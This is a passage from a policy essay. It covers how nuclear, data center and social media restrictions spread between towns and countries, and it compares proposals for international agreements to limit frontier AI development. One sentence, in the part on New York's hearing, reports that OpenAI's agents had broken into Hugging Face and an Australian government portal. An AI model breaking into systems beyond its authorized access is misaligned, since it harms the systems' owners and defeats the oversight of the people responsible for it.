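Governments signed the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty, usually called the Treaty of Rarotonga, six months after the Buchanan refusal, but they did not copy New Zealand's port ban. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. and New Zealand* reports that New Zealand's Labour governments of the early 1970s had consulted Pacific neighbors about a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. The idea for the treaty was therefore about a decade older than the ban. The United States signed the treaty's protocols for nuclear powers only in 1996 and has never ratified them.

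The port ban may have had its largest effect on the United States. Bush removed tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships in 1991 mainly because of changes in the Soviet Union. But Nukestrat argues that the Navy's weapons were included in the cuts partly because some senior officials had begun to think nuclear port visits did too much political damage, after New Zealand's refusal, Denmark's election and disputes in Japan, the Philippines and Sweden. If so, the pressure came from many separate disputes over ship visits, and several of those countries had anti-nuclear policies before New Zealand did.

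In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and New Zealand ratified it the following year. The treaty forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons or to let other countries station them on their territory, but it doesn't explicitly forbid visits by nuclear-armed ships, so New Zealand's distinctive rule was again left out. The campaign for the treaty drew less on New Zealand's ban than on the land mine treaty and on conferences about the humanitarian effects of nuclear war that Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted in 2013 and 2014. New Zealand mainly contributed a vote and the example of a Western country that had lived under such a ban for thirty years.

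More than 70 states, over a third of the world's total, have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm usually needs about a third of states before it spreads rapidly, but that it also needs critical states, meaning those without which its goal is compromised. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and on the day of the vote to adopt it, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to. A treaty against frontier AI signed only by countries without frontier developers would probably end up in the same position.

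New Zealand itself has been cautious about taking the same approach to autonomous weapons. In 2021, when the disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, spoke of a leading role in regulating them, The Conversation reported that the country had not joined the 30 states then calling for a ban. Its armed forces wanted to keep working with the United States and Australia, which were investing heavily in military AI, and some local technology companies hoped for military customers. Later that year the government supported international rules banning some of these weapons, but it did not pass a domestic law first, as it had for nuclear ships.

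### Bloomington's invitation

Bloomington's council passed its resolution on AI by nine votes to none. The resolution urged a federal moratorium and asked federal representatives to work for international agreements so that the same rules would apply worldwide. It called on other local governments to join Bloomington "in raising awareness" about artificial general intelligence and developing shared safeguards.

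Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the resolution, had also contacted Indiana University researchers who work on AI safety (Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*). His sources, listed in the resolution's footnotes, include warnings from well-known scientists, a call for a global pause that Anthropic made five days before the vote, and open letters from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The footnotes don't cite any other council's resolution, so Bloomington seems to have taken its position from the national debate.

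No other council is known to have acted on the call in Bloomington's resolution. The Bloomington Common Council sent copies only to state and federal officials, which made a response a little less likely, and it offered other councils no model text or meeting to attend. Takoma Park's nuclear-free ordinance, by contrast, gave other towns wording they could adopt. But the nuclear-free movement took years to spread, and Bloomington's resolution is only months old.

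New York City's council held a hearing on AI risk on October 5, 2026, with witnesses from AI companies and recently departed employees, the broadcaster KSAT reported. The hearing put testimony on the record but imposed no binding restrictions. Nothing suggests that New York was responding to Bloomington. By October, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, which gave the council its own reasons to ask questions.

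### Did towns copy their data center limits?

The hundreds of local data center limits of 2026 are a better test because many contain numbers. The 25-megawatt cap is the strongest sign of copying. If the number has no clear technical basis, as critics say, Trenton and other towns are unlikely to have chosen it independently. If they took it from the proposed Ohio initiative, they copied a draft that campaigners were circulating and may not have looked at how any other town's ban had worked.

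The usual length of about a year is much weaker evidence of copying, because courts tend to accept it and a competent lawyer would recommend it even to a council that didn't know about the others. Seattle's ordinance, Maine's bill and the New York legislature's bill all use the figure of 20, but that could come from a shared idea of how large an ordinary data center gets. Seattle measured in megavolt-amperes and the two states in megawatts, which suggests that they didn't simply copy each other's text.

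Many of the limits on data centers cluster in Michigan and Georgia. Copying between neighbors could explain this, but so could developers looking for land in the same regions. Competition between towns may also make bans easier to pass, because when one town bans data centers, residents nearby have reason to fear that the developer will come to them. Competition had the opposite effect in the smoking debate, where restaurant owners feared that a rule would send their customers to the next town.

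It seems that councils copied the form of the limits from other towns, but that demand for them was mostly local. Trenton's voters already faced a 250-megawatt project, so they had reason to object without another town's example. Comparing the ordinances' full texts, and when each town first heard from a developer, would settle much of this question.

Copying is clearer in state laws on frontier developers, where New York and Illinois both followed California's design. Developers preferred similar rules in every state, so this is partly a case of competition in Shipan and Volden's sense, where governments gain from uniformity. California is also home to several of the developers.

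### Australia's under-16 rule

In November 2024, Australia's parliament banned social media accounts for children under 16, effective December 10, 2025. Platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Because the law binds foreign companies and Australia has about 27 million people, it is a useful test of whether one mid-sized country's digital restriction spreads to others.

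Other governments moved quickly, and some cited Australia. In May 2025, New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, backed a bill that closely followed Australia's approach and set the same age limit. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that she was watching Australia's policy closely. In November, Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, announced that his country would bar under-16s from social media the next year, and said officials were studying how Australia and others checked ages.

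Other governments had their own reasons and drafts for limiting children's use of social media. A 2023 French law, which never took effect, would have required parental consent for users under 15, and the National Assembly voted for an under-15 ban in January 2026. Denmark's government chose 15 in late 2025, with an exception for parents who consent. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a ban for under-16s in February 2026, but his government had already drafted a bill in 2024 to raise the age of consent for data use to 16. Florida banned accounts for children under 14 eight months before Australia's vote.

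Australia showed that a national parliament could pass such a ban and that the big platforms would comply instead of leaving, though the idea did not originate there. Most of these governments announced their plans before the Australian rule took effect or within weeks afterward, so they can't have been learning from its effects on children.

Australia's social media age limit had advantages that a limit on frontier AI lacks. It protects children, and parents in every country see the same apps on their children's phones. It also works country by country, so Malaysia's ban can keep Malaysian children off TikTok whether or not Indonesia or the United States does the same. This suggests that rules on what an AI service may offer residents, such as age limits for chatbots, are much more likely to spread than rules on training.

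### Middle powers acting together

Developers can easily get around a local ban by moving, which is why *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for closing off the most powerful kinds of AI, calls for prohibiting their development by international agreement. Proposals differ on which countries should start. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organizations, have proposed that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for the great powers, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes beginning with the United States and China.

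| | Middle-power coalition | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | Members have 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | The United States and China agree to lead it |
| Main tools | Export controls on AI chips and software; limits on importing outsiders' AI services; rising penalties | Limits on training, inspection of chips, limits on some AI research |
| Why others join | Staying out costs more as the coalition grows | The two powers' influence, access to AI infrastructure, sanctions if needed |
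| What has to be true | Members accept heavy costs before a great power joins, and act early enough | Both governments come to see superintelligence as too dangerous to race for |

#### What the coalition assumes

The coalition's threshold is based on members' shares of world output and population, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third counts every state equally. The European Union and India together would roughly meet the coalition's threshold, with about 21 percent of output and 23 percent of the population. New Zealand would add only about 0.25 percent of output and less than 0.1 percent of the population, though its signature might help persuade others.

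The plan is based on the belief that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that nobody can close. Middle powers would then be at the winner's mercy, so it would be rational for them to make large sacrifices now to prevent the race. Penalties would escalate from export controls to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. A government that expects AI to arrive gradually, with several competitors close together, has little reason to accept the plan.

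The other weak point is timing. The planners concede that a great power that thinks it is about to win may accept any temporary economic loss. A coalition would therefore have to form while the danger still looks distant, when voters are least willing to bear the economic cost.

Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take, which he reads as including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He sees no way any American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. New Zealand's dispute with the United States fits his view, since Washington cut military ties over port access alone. A coalition that tried to stop American companies from building their main product would provoke a much stronger response, although it would also have far more trade to bargain with than New Zealand did.

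Forethought, a research group, recommends nearly the opposite. It wants middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and to keep their economic and military leverage by building things that powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. It also wants them to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Forethought accepts that superintelligence may come. A country could hardly follow both plans, because the coalition would use its leverage on sanctions now, while Forethought would save it for later.

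#### What the American and Chinese route assumes

The plan from Scher and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit computing power more strictly than any existing law. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval above 10^22. The 18,000-chip data center from the earlier example could do 10^24 operations in about 15 hours. Inspectors would need access to the chips.

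They favor starting with the United States and China partly because of how quickly competitors could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Every country must join eventually, but they expect nearly all the others to follow the United States and China. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

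That doesn't explain why the two would stop. Opponents point out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing is against a state's interest. If a government expects that winning the race could destroy it as surely as losing, it may prefer a mutual halt out of self-interest. This depends on governments believing that winning is so dangerous, and countries without a developer can influence that belief by publishing evidence, hosting talks and reporting incidents.

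Small states could also influence whether great powers comply with an agreement after it starts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a limit on training, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Great powers would then face few material penalties for cheating, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation would matter more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but he is unsure they will. If they do, the disapproval of many small trading partners would give great powers some reason to comply.

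For a country like New Zealand, most of the work under Scher and colleagues' draft would be the mundane job of finding chips, registering them and letting inspectors in. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. That limit would affect universities and mid-sized companies as well as frontier developers.
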